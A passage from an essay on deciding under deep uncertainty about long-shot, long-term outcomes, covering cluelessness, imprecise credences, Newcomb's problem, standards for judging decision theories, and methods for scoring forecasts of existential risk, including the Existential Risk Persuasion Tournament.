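If only these direct benefits count, bednets are clearly better. But if 10¹⁷ people could live in the future, changing the risk of human extinction by one in 10¹⁷ matters as much as saving one life. Nobody can estimate the effect of either donation that precisely, or even say whether it raises or lowers the risk. Mogensen argues that a reasonable donor's set will therefore include at least one probability function on which the wishes have higher expected value, in which case maximality doesn't require her to choose bednets.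 He admits he can't prove this and is relying on intuition.

He is inclined to believe that bednets are better than the wishes, but he knows of no decision theory that supports this conclusion while giving due weight to both the distant future and how deeply uncertain we are.

Cluelessness weakens the donor's case for saving the one person as well as her case for the project. Saving that person will have its own unknown effects on the risk of extinction, so it is not a sure good if she counts every consequence.

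### Consequences nobody has thought of

The problem is worse if some consequences have never occurred to us. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that ordinary expected value can't handle this. The outcomes we can think of, such as "humanity settles other planets", are also too vague to have precise values. He proposes that one act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every plausible way of filling in the details.

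DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, concludes that concern for everyone's welfare, now and in the future, gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other. He thinks people can still be guided by honesty or compassion, so he doesn't infer that nothing matters.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the consequences we haven't thought of will cancel out in expectation, because discovering a new consequence should change our view of those still undiscovered. We then can't keep treating good and bad surprises as exactly balanced. A reader answered that such a discovery must indicate which way to adjust our estimates. DiGiovanni thinks our information supports adjustments in different directions and that the overall adjustment is unclear.

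We don't usually consider ourselves clueless about ordinary decisions, even though they also involve things we haven't thought of. DiGiovanni answers that we understand everyday situations much better and have often succeeded in them before, whereas people trying to improve the distant future keep finding considerations that reverse their conclusions. This is a difference of degree, so people can still disagree about cases like the diplomat's, which affect the distant future but also involve some fairly familiar human behaviour.

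In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of this argument and received 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and DiGiovanni's co-author Jesse Clifton. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the essays didn't significantly change the judges' minds, but two of the winners identified real difficulties with maximality.

Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* won first prize. To see its main idea, suppose a donor has two probability functions and three projects. The first project saves 10 expected lives under one function and none under the other, the second does the reverse, and the third saves 4 under both. Maximality permits the third project, because neither of the others beats it under both functions. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 5 expected lives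 under both. The donor therefore has reason to prefer the coin toss to the third project, even though she can't rank the first two.

Such cases are harder to find in practice, and Thornley has conceded that one proposed test for them doesn't work. Clifton adds that if an act may be terrible under one function, the fact that it is the best option under another is weak support for it.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, objects that a single conflicting function can change what maximality requires. If the donor's range is +1 to +3 in a billion and enough people are at risk, she must fund the project. If she adds one function that gives −0.001, she no longer has to, even if funding is still better on all her other functions. Vinding prefers to say that one option can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree, and suggests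 comparing the midpoints of their ranges.

Clifton objects that adding the same background to both options can reverse this comparison. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions:

| Expected value | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
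| B and background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Option A has the higher midpoint when the options are considered on their own, but option B has the higher midpoint once the background is included. Anyone who thinks ancient Egypt is irrelevant to our choices will dislike this result. Vinding replies that the result may be reasonable if we are comparing our expectations about the whole world, because the same background can change those expectations differently for each option.

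### The deer and the garden

The donor still has to do something with her money, and some people think that her choice will reveal a probability whether she likes it or not. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* gives the example of someone who wants to go for a walk but has heard at the pub that deer are eating people's gardens. If you stay at home, you can shoo them away. Suppose losing your garden would be as bad as missing ten walks:

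| | Deer come | No deer |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If *p* is the probability that the deer come, walking has an expected utility of 1 − *p* and staying has 0.9, so walking is the better choice only if *p* is below 10%. If you go for the walk, you are treating the probability as less than 10%, even if you insist that nobody can estimate it.

If you haven't decided how much the garden is worth, your choice fits several combinations of probability and value. Staying could mean that you see a 1% chance of deer and value the garden at 150 walks, or that you see a 10% chance and value it at 15. Other choices would narrow this down. Suppose you could win a million dollars by betting either that the deer will come or that a particular ball will be drawn at random from an urn of 20. The ball has a 5% chance, so you should bet on it if you give the deer a 1% chance, and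 on the deer if you give them 10%.

By the same reasoning, if 10 billion people are at risk and the donor saves the one person, she acts as if the project improves the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by less than 1 in 10 billion. If she funds the project, she acts as if the improvement is larger than that.

Carlsmith's argument applies to people who want their choices to fit expected utility theory. Even for them, acting as if a probability is below 10% is different from believing that it is. You might have gone for the walk because a coin landed heads, which isn't evidence about deer. Clifton and DiGiovanni make this point about the standard theorems in *Winning isn't enough*. If you avoid sure losses, a precise prior can describe your behaviour, but that prior may have nothing to do with your beliefs, and you needn't use it to make decisions. DiGiovanni adds that being forced to choose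 doesn't give you a reason to think one option has better consequences.

Carlsmith accepts that there is often no true probability to discover and that "you just have to decide". He thinks people should take responsibility for the numbers their choices imply, whereas his critics think people can choose without endorsing any number. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, takes up an intermediate suggestion by the philosopher Sarah Moss that a person with imprecise credences who has to act can identify with one precise credence for that decision.

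### Avoiding a sure loss

Lennertz responds to the philosopher Adam Elga, who argued in 2010 that no plausible rule tells people how to act on imprecise credences. In an example that Mogensen discusses, someone offers you two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. If you accept both, you are certain to gain $5.

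Suppose your credence in the claim ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet's expected value then ranges from $12.50 down to −$5, and the second's from −$7.50 up to $10. Maximality lets you refuse either bet, so you could refuse both and miss a certain gain. You can avoid this by applying the rule to whole plans:

| Plan | Value at 10% | Value at 50% | Value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
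| Accept only the first | $12.50 | $2.50 | −$5 |
| Accept only the second | −$7.50 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Accepting both bets is better than refusing both under every probability function, so you can't plan to refuse both. You may choose any of the other three plans. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe a rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, and point out that people who follow it are immune to sure losses. They can choose among the permitted plans using any further principle, such as maximin or respect for moral rules.

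You do have to remember your plan. If you refuse the first bet because you intend to accept the second, you must then accept the second, even though you could have refused it if it had been the only offer. As with Tarsney's way of living with unsettled preferences, your earlier choices limit your later ones. Some philosophers reject this because they think your past plans don't affect what is rational for you now.

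A person who accepts only the first bet acts as if their credence in the claim were below 40%, because accepting only that bet has the highest expected value at those credences. They may still believe that the evidence supports anything from 10% to 80%. The donor's case is simpler because she makes only one choice. Neither the project nor saving the one person is certain to turn out worse than the other, so a rule against sure losses permits both.

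## What it means for a decision theory to succeed

A donor faced with conflicting decision rules might want to use whichever works best. An engineer can choose between two pumps by running both and measuring the flow. But it is unclear what the donor should measure if nobody will ever observe the payoffs.

There are three separate things to judge about the diplomat and her secure channel. Her choice was *rational* if it made sense given her aims and what she could know at the time. She *achieved* her aim if the channel really did prevent a war. Her achievement is *known* if somebody can tell that it did. These judgements can come apart:

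| Case | Rational? | Achieved? | Known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon sets a broken leg, which heals straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To make money, someone pays $2 for a one-in-ten-million chance of $1 million, and wins | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers launch a carefully tested rocket, which explodes | Yes | No | No |
| The channel prevents a war | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| The channel makes no difference, and peace lasts anyway | Perhaps | No | No |

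The last two cases both end in peace, and a historian may never be able to tell which one happened.

The diplomat could describe her aim more modestly, as making war less likely. She would then succeed if the channel lowered the risk, even if war later broke out, and she could still fail, for example if nobody ever answered the line. But people can't make a pursuit successful just by redefining success. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, cites the philosopher David Velleman's point that almost any principle passes its own test if its supporters may decide what counts as success. For example, a rule of always cooperating never fails if success means "an effort at cooperation".

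### Judging by results

The simplest way to judge a decision theory is by the actual outcomes of following it. This works well when there is no uncertainty, since a rule that passes over the best available outcome is clearly a bad one. Verbeek shows how chance complicates this with a choice between $1 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. Someone who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk should take the gamble, which is worth $10 on average. Nine out of ten people who take it will get nothing. It would be a fallacy to conclude that they chose badly, or that the tenth person chose well because they won $100. Psychologists call the tendency to judge decisions by their results *outcome bias*.

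The results of a choice also come too late to guide it. Verbeek discusses an example from the philosopher David Gauthier, in which someone's life goes better because they bought a lottery ticket that was a bad bet. If the buyer had known at the time that the ticket would win, they would not have thought it irrational to buy it.

A result can still be evidence about how well someone chose. Suppose 10% of engineers are careless. A careless engineer's bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and a careful engineer's has a chance of one in 10,000. If a bridge collapses, there is a 92% chance that its engineer was careless. But when a long shot fails, the failure is almost no evidence about whether the project was sensible or worthless, because a sensible project with a one-in-10,000 chance of success fails 99.99% of the time and a worthless one fails every time.

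### Judging by the long run

We could instead ask how a rule would perform over many repetitions, so that good and bad luck even out. This works for an insurer, but with small probabilities it takes a very long time. If each attempt has one chance in a million of succeeding, these are the chances of at least one success:

| Independent attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
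| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

It takes about 384 million attempts to be 95% sure that the average result will be within 10% of the expected value. The diplomat thinks her chance of preventing a war is one in ten thousand, so it would take about 6,900 careers like hers to have an even chance of preventing one. At 40 years per career, that is more than 270,000 years of work.

Thousands of people could do such work at the same time, but their luck evens out only if their chances of success are independent. If Pascal pays a million muggers who all claim the same kind of magic, and there is no such magic, none of them will deliver. He has in effect made the same bet a million times. Similarly, if leaders in a crisis never trust what they hear over a secure channel, 10,000 channels will prevent no more wars than one.

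A person could also count all the different gambles they take in a lifetime as one long run. That helps if the stakes are similar. If one gamble has a possible payoff of 10¹⁷ lives and the others have payoffs of a few lives each, winning the others can't make up for losing the large one.

Some disasters leave no chance to try again. If a policy has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, there is about a 50% chance that it will do so within 69 years. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) raise this problem for mathematical results about learning from experience. These results are often about *regret*, the difference between how well you did and how well the best strategy would have done. A commuter with two routes to work can try both and then mostly use the faster one, so that the average regret per trip shrinks toward zero. This works because the commuter can see how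 long each trip took, and a slow trip doesn't prevent later ones. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that people who work to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI can't directly observe whether a particular measure prevented one, and may have no second chance if it didn't.

### Avoiding certain losses

A weaker standard is that a decision rule should at least not lead people into choices that are certain to turn out worse than others they could have made. Meeting this standard requires neither luck nor repetition. The academic who kept paying the dean and the fanatic who gives up the deluxe blue ticket both fail it.

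But people can pass the test and still disagree about almost every long shot. Suppose three donors each want to save as many lives as possible in expectation, and a project might prevent a catastrophe that would kill 10 billion people. They could instead save one person for certain:

| Donor's credence that the project will prevent the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 1,000 | Project |
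| One in a trillion | 0.01 | Save one |
| One in 10 quadrillion | 0.000001 | Save one |

None of the donors has to accept a guaranteed loss. Even someone who thinks that painting a shed green will probably prevent a war can avoid such a loss, as long as their beliefs and choices are consistent with one another.

Theorems about certain losses don't determine which credences you should have. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that if you choose one set and maximize expected utility on the grounds that this is the simplest way to stay consistent, you are relying on a preference for simplicity, which doesn't follow from the ban on certain losses.

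The philosopher Brian Hedden questions even this standard when the choices happen at different times. On his view, called *time-slice rationality*, you today and you tomorrow are in effect different decision-makers, so tomorrow you may have no duty to spare today's self a loss.

### Newcomb's problem

Another way to judge decision theories is to compare how rich their followers become. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. In the version from Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega places two boxes in front of you, one transparent and one opaque. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Omega has already made its prediction and left, and it was right about all of the last 100 people.

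Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, uses a less impressive predictor, an AI system that is right 90% of the time:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by its probability given that you choose the act. It recommends taking one box, because people who do so usually find the million. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by what it can bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in them and taking both always gives you $1,000 more. The "why ain'cha rich?" objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box usually end up richer than people who take both.

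*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) raises the same question for evidential decision theorists when both boxes are transparent. If you can already see the million, leaving the $1,000 behind gives you no further good news, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the larger box empty. Someone who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million will usually find the million there.

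Greene proposes testing decision theories as if they were drugs in a trial. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenters vary. If they keep the prediction fixed and vary the act, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If they vary the theory that people follow from some time before the prediction, theories that recommend taking one box earn more. Greene thinks this difference explains much of the disagreement. A *success-first* theory is one chosen by the second kind of experiment, on the grounds that being rational shouldn't be a handicap when everyone has the same abilities, beliefs and luck.

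The trial has to be fair. A demon killing everyone who follows causal decision theory is not evidence against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who take a drug is not evidence against the drug. Greene considers several theories that try to do well in fair trials and finds none of them fully satisfactory. One recommends making plans and keeping to them, but this doesn't help someone who first hears about the prediction when the boxes arrive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later offered *functional decision theory*, which recommends taking one box even when both are transparent. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes their standard as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

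Nobody rewards the diplomat for a prediction about her career, so the two theories will usually agree about her. Greene's method doesn't test whether she has judged a long shot correctly. It concerns thought experiments in which people's credences match the real chances, because a theory shouldn't be faulted for someone's false beliefs. If the diplomat gives her channel one chance in ten thousand, then one in ten thousand channels succeeds in the experiment, so she can't use the result to check her figure.

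The same assumption would support handing a wallet to Bostrom's mugger. In the experiment, one mugger in 10 quadrillion keeps his promise, so people who hand over their wallets gain about 100 happy days on average. They would look very successful, but we doubt Pascal's decision because of his credence, which the experiment assumes is correct.

The experiment also measures success by average payoff, the standard that cautious donors object to. Suppose thousands of donors each save one person for certain, and the same number each take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second group saves about ten times as many people. But if we pair each cautious donor with a gambler, the cautious one does better in about 99% of pairs. We need a reason from outside the experiment to prefer one of these measures.

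### Wealth and what a choice adds to it

Gallow gives the reply to a character called Chloe, who took both boxes and won $1,000, while her friend Erica took only one and won $1 million. Chloe says the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. She also mentions Fred, who saw a million dollars in a transparent box and left the extra $1,000 behind. Erica thinks Fred chose badly, yet he ended up richer than she did in that game. Erica answers that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

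Chloe tries to make the comparison fair by asking how each person would have done with the other's opportunities. But in another game, both choices fail her test. The predictor, now 80% reliable, puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects you not to open. Whichever door you choose, you win $20 on average, when the other door would have given you $80 on average.

She eventually stops trying to equalize opportunities and looks at how much wealth each choice creates. Similarly, we don't call someone a wise investor because they inherited a fortune. Taking both boxes always leaves Erica with $1,000 more than taking one would. In the door case, each choice wastes $60 on average, so Chloe may choose either door.

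Her new standard has a cost. In a third game, envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is 90% reliable:

| Choice | Average winnings | What the other envelope would have given | Amount wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe takes X because it wastes less, and ends up with half as much money as Erica. She accepts that irrational people can end up better off than rational ones. Erica finds this silly, and neither persuades the other.

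Chloe's idea seems more useful for judging an achievement than for deciding which envelope to take. If the diplomat retires after 40 years of peace, she may have inherited that peace, and we should credit her only with what her channel added. In Gallow's games, the rules determine what the other choice would have given, but nobody can look up what would have happened without the channel. We could estimate it, but we would be relying on the same credence she used to decide.

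### Systematized winning

Yudkowsky thinks people should judge their idea of rationality by whether it helps them win. He developed this view in response to Newcomb's problem, and later called rationality "systematized winning". He uses "winning" to mean getting whatever you care about, including other people's happiness or a good future a million years from now. He thinks you should reconsider what you call rational if people you call irrational predictably do better than you. He worried about people who lose again and again, and console themselves that they reasoned properly while the universe treated them unfairly.

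Some of his readers objected that a rational person can aim to win but may not succeed. One imagined a planet where nearly everyone is poor and the only way to get rich is a lottery whose tickets cost more than they are worth, so all the rich people there made a bad bet. Another pointed out that success also depends on factors such as intelligence, willpower and inherited money. Even for someone who wants to learn to think better, success in life is a slow and noisy test of progress.

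Some of these objections are to a stronger claim than Yudkowsky intended. He has since explained that how much you are winning is a check on how rational you can claim to have been. That check is sensible for a trader who expects to make money every year and should suspect the method after five years of losses. But a donor who backs projects with a one-in-a-million chance of success can fail every year for a lifetime and have no reason to change course. The check works only on people who predict fairly frequent success, because the donor can explain her failures in the same way whether her estimates are good or worthless.

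### What has worked before

A donor could trust a way of thinking because it has worked on problems where she saw the results. Clifton and DiGiovanni think such a record is useful only if we have reason to believe that whatever made the method work before will make it work now. Gut feelings may be good for judging character but bad for picking stocks, and psychology helps explain why.

Suppose the diplomat has correctly predicted 90 of the last 100 votes on arms treaties. This gives her some reason to trust her judgement about whether the two governments will approve the channel, but less about whether a president who has just heard that missiles are on their way will pick up the phone. She could also compare the channel with other attempts to prevent wars, or with other rarely used emergency equipment. Each comparison may suggest a different chance of success, and she can't determine from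 the records alone which to use.

She has to decide which cases are relevantly similar. If she defends that decision by saying that her sense of similarity has served her well before, she is relying on another record and must explain why that one applies. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the explanation must eventually rest on some principle that she accepts for reasons other than its past success. Checking forecasts about earlier steps toward a payoff would bring what she can test closer to what she wants to know, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

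### Judgements about particular cases

Many people reject a decision rule because it gives an answer they feel sure is wrong in a particular case. For example, it requires Pascal to hand over his wallet, or gives no reason to prefer bednets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Clifton and DiGiovanni object to this when the same people believe that only consequences matter. A strong feeling that bednets are better might be evidence about their consequences. But if we have no reason to think our feelings track effects on the distant future, they can't show that bednets have better consequences overall. Someone who still insists that bednets are better seems to be giving up the idea that only consequences matter.

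Philosophers often use cases like these to test decision theories. In one that Greene discusses, Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer. She thinks smokers get cancer more often only because the same medical condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Most people's intuition is that she should smoke. Greene prefers to argue that if she didn't smoke, she would give up the pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer, which would be a reason to smoke even if nobody had the intuition.

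That kind of explanation is possible because the story specifies what causes cancer. We don't know the relevant causes well enough to explain the diplomat's channel or the donor's bednets in the same way. Our intuitions about these cases may be poor evidence, but we can't replace them with the results of a well-described experiment.

### Principles that don't depend on winning

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that, without further assumptions, each of these four standards (long-run results, guaranteed losses, past performance and judgements about cases) either allows a very wide range of beliefs and choices or measures something other than what we ultimately care about. They argue that we therefore need principles that we accept because they seem right on reflection. Their examples include Occam's razor and the principle of indifference, which Greaves used to give matching stories the same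 credence.

We can't justify Occam's razor by its past success. As Yudkowsky has pointed out, the hypothesis that Occam's razor worked until 8 October 2007 and then stopped fitted everything people had seen by that date. We reject this hypothesis because it is more complicated than supposing the razor still works, but that reasoning already assumes Occam's razor.

Velleman reached a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. Choosing a decision rule because it brings success is itself a decision, so we would need a rule for making it. Verbeek thinks this begs the question against someone who cares only whether accepting a rule brings success, and not whether the rule is true. In the toxin puzzle, for example, a millionaire will pay you a million dollars today if you form a real intention to drink a mildly harmful poison tomorrow. Being someone who keeps to plans would help you get the money,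 whether or not you have a good reason to drink the poison afterwards. But a person who accepts a rule because it brings success has to be able to tell that it does, and with unverifiable long shots that is the point in dispute.

*Winning isn't enough* argues that avoiding certain losses is not enough to settle every decision. One reader complained that nobody believes it is, which may be true. But the argument is also a reply to people who say that imprecise credences perform worse than precise ones. Since a person with imprecise credences can also avoid certain losses, those people need to explain what they mean by "worse".

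Another reader suggested that a person who doesn't know whether an act is good or bad can sometimes still tell that one plan is better than another. Suppose a donor might give $1,000 to a risky research programme, and a report that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable will come out tomorrow. She has two probability functions. On the optimistic one, each $1,000 saves three lives in expectation after a favourable report and one after an unfavourable report. On the pessimistic one, each $1,000 costs one life after a favourable report and three after an unfavourable report. She has three plans:

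| Plan | Optimistic function | Pessimistic function |
|---|---|---|
| Give $1,000 whatever the report says | 2 | −2 |
| Give $2,000 if it is favourable, otherwise nothing | 3 | −1 |
| Give nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank the second plan above the first, though she gives the same amount on average under either. So caring about consequences narrows her options, even though she can't tell whether the programme does more good than harm. But the two functions disagree about whether the second plan is better than giving nothing. One of the authors made a similar reply, that following new information may be better than ignoring it, but this doesn't show that investigating the question is better than leaving it alone.

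Clifton and DiGiovanni's alternative principles may not settle much either. Occam's razor favours simple explanations, but "the channel would calm leaders" and "the channel would make leaders careless" are about equally simple. In the original mugging, a penalty for complexity failed to offset the larger promises. The size of the penalty also depends on the language we use to describe each hypothesis. If a description is 20 bits longer in one programming language than in another, the hypothesis's starting probability is about a million times lower under the first. Without evidence to correct it, that difference can decide whether a long shot is worth taking.

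Someone who accepts precise probabilities, Occam's razor and expected utility can combine them into a definite standard of success, and other combinations of principles give other standards. Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgement when the principles they accept don't settle a question, even though this may lead to cluelessness about how to help the distant future.

Someone who can't believe that result could ask why intuitions about general principles should count for more than intuitions about cases. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept principles because, on reflection, they can't deny them, and other people feel the same way about some cases. Verbeek suggests justifying decision rules by how well all our judgements fit together, with success as one consideration among several. This approach seems more reasonable than giving either kind of intuition the final word. It also means that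 two careful people could settle on different rules.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is better. On this view, the debate is more like an argument about the best programming language than one about the structure of a molecule. Clifton and DiGiovanni can accept this. They compare the question to ethics, where people who doubt that moral facts exist can still think carefully about which principles they find most convincing.

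### Losing a gamble that was worth taking

Suppose a donor passes up a rescue that is sure to succeed for a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and the gamble fails, as she knew it probably would. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* defends her choice, arguing that what happens if you win is sometimes worth a predictable loss. In his view, a career spent working to prevent a 1% existential risk can be worthwhile for the same reason. Expected utility theory alone doesn't determine which losses are worth risking.

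All 1,000 people are dead, including the one the donor could have saved. Carlsmith insists that acting reasonably doesn't make such a loss any smaller, because the actual outcome is what matters. The donor can say she would make the same choice again with the same information, but the rescue still failed, and reasoning well wasn't part of what she was trying to achieve.

He also warns people who take long shots not to stop trying to win. "It was always a long shot" is no excuse for letting the odds get worse. This advice is easy to forget when nobody will see the result. Suppose the diplomat's channel would save 300 million lives if it prevented a war, and she lets the equipment decay until the chance of that falls from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Peace will almost certainly continue and nobody will blame her, but her neglect reduces the expected number of lives saved by 15,000.

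## Testing a long shot before its payoff is due

Several things have to happen before the diplomat's channel can prevent a war, and she can check some of them. Suppose she arrived at her estimate of one in ten thousand like this:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Can she check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments install the channel | 1 in 2 | Yes |
| Officers answer it promptly in exercises | 1 in 2 | Yes |
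| A crisis arises in which it could matter | 1 in 50 | Perhaps |
| It prevents a war that would otherwise have broken out | 1 in 50 | No |

If the first two steps succeed, her estimate rises to one in 2,500. If either fails, it falls to about zero. Success raises her estimate only fourfold because she already thought there was a one in four chance that both steps would succeed. The remaining one in 2,500 is a forecast about crises and wars, and she needs some way to tell whether it is any good.

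### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a probability forecast by comparing it with what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose an analyst thinks a treaty has a 70% chance of passing:

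| Reported chance | Score if it passes | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

An analyst who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect the best score by reporting 70%. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody will be left to calculate the score if it happens. A forecast of 0% will get the best score whenever someone is left to calculate it, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report 0% whatever they believe.

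Survival is also weak evidence about who was right. If you find extinction forecasts of 1% and 6% equally credible and humanity survives, your credence in the lower one should rise only from 50% to about 51%. With forecasts of one in a million and one in a billion, the change would be too small to notice.

### Shorter-term questions

Forecasters can instead answer questions about the next few years whose answers should affect the long-term forecast. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that an engineered virus will kill most of humanity this century. You also think the chance that a laboratory will accidentally release a dangerous engineered virus within five years is 40% if the catastrophe is coming and 10% otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, a release would raise your 5% to about 17%, and five years without one would lower it to about 3.4%. A forecast of how many biology papers will appear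 next year might be easier to score, but learning the number would hardly change your estimate.

The weakness of this method is that it doesn't test the 40% and the 10%. Scoring can show who predicted the accident best, but not who was right about what it implies for the rest of the century. If two people disagree about the catastrophe but give the accident the same probability, the result can't show which of them is the better forecaster.

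*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, and research into which early indicators predict later capabilities. That research could eventually test some links between near and distant events, but not a link to an event that happens only once.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, your best guess about their median is also your best guess about the truth.

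*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone says zero, they all win, and none of them gains by working harder. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. This assumes that the modelling would lead all three to the same answer.

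Forecasters may also collude with friends in the other group, or leave out information they think the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams help less when everyone makes the same mistake. A forecaster who knows that the other group relies on a faulty model will earn more by copying its error than by correcting it.

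The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases later that month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both groups did better than a third whose prizes didn't depend on their answers. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought likely, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching the panel.

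In August 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from Covid. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast for total American Covid deaths that year was 280,000, and the true figure was about 379,000. Their agreement didn't reveal this shared error. Of 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

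The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honest opinions even when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted:

1. Organisers ask many virologists whether a serious laboratory accident is likely within 50 years.
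2. On average, the virologists predict that 25% will say yes. In fact, 40% do.
3. Everyone who said yes scores the logarithm of 40/25, or about 0.47. Everyone who said no scores the logarithm of 60/75, or about −0.22.
4. Each person also earns points for predicting the shares accurately.

Honest answers tend to earn more points because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects an accident will usually predict more yes answers than someone who doesn't, and will therefore think that the group underestimates how common "yes" is. Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same prior and expect each other to be honest. According to Karger and colleagues, later research found that the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But an honest answer can still be wrong, and the 40% would earn the same points if they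 all believed the same mistaken article.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply such methods to human extinction took place between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to answer 172 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged the groups so that experts and superforecasters could debate each other and revise their forecasts.

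The organisers of the forecasting tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* couldn't sensibly pay people for being right about extinction. Most of the prize money was instead for persuading others, predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and guessing what other participants would say.

The institute reported the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). These were the median forecasts:

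| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were weighing all the evidence carefully. It is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

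Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Those most worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried others were. These results might be a reason to trust the lower estimates, but a person with an unusual opinion can misjudge the majority and still be right about the danger.

How the organisers phrased the questions may also have affected the numbers. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute told a reader that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. Even a much smaller effect would matter for long shots, because the two estimates of what a donation achieves in Tarsney's calculation differ by a factor of only 2,500.

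### How the forecasters did by 2025

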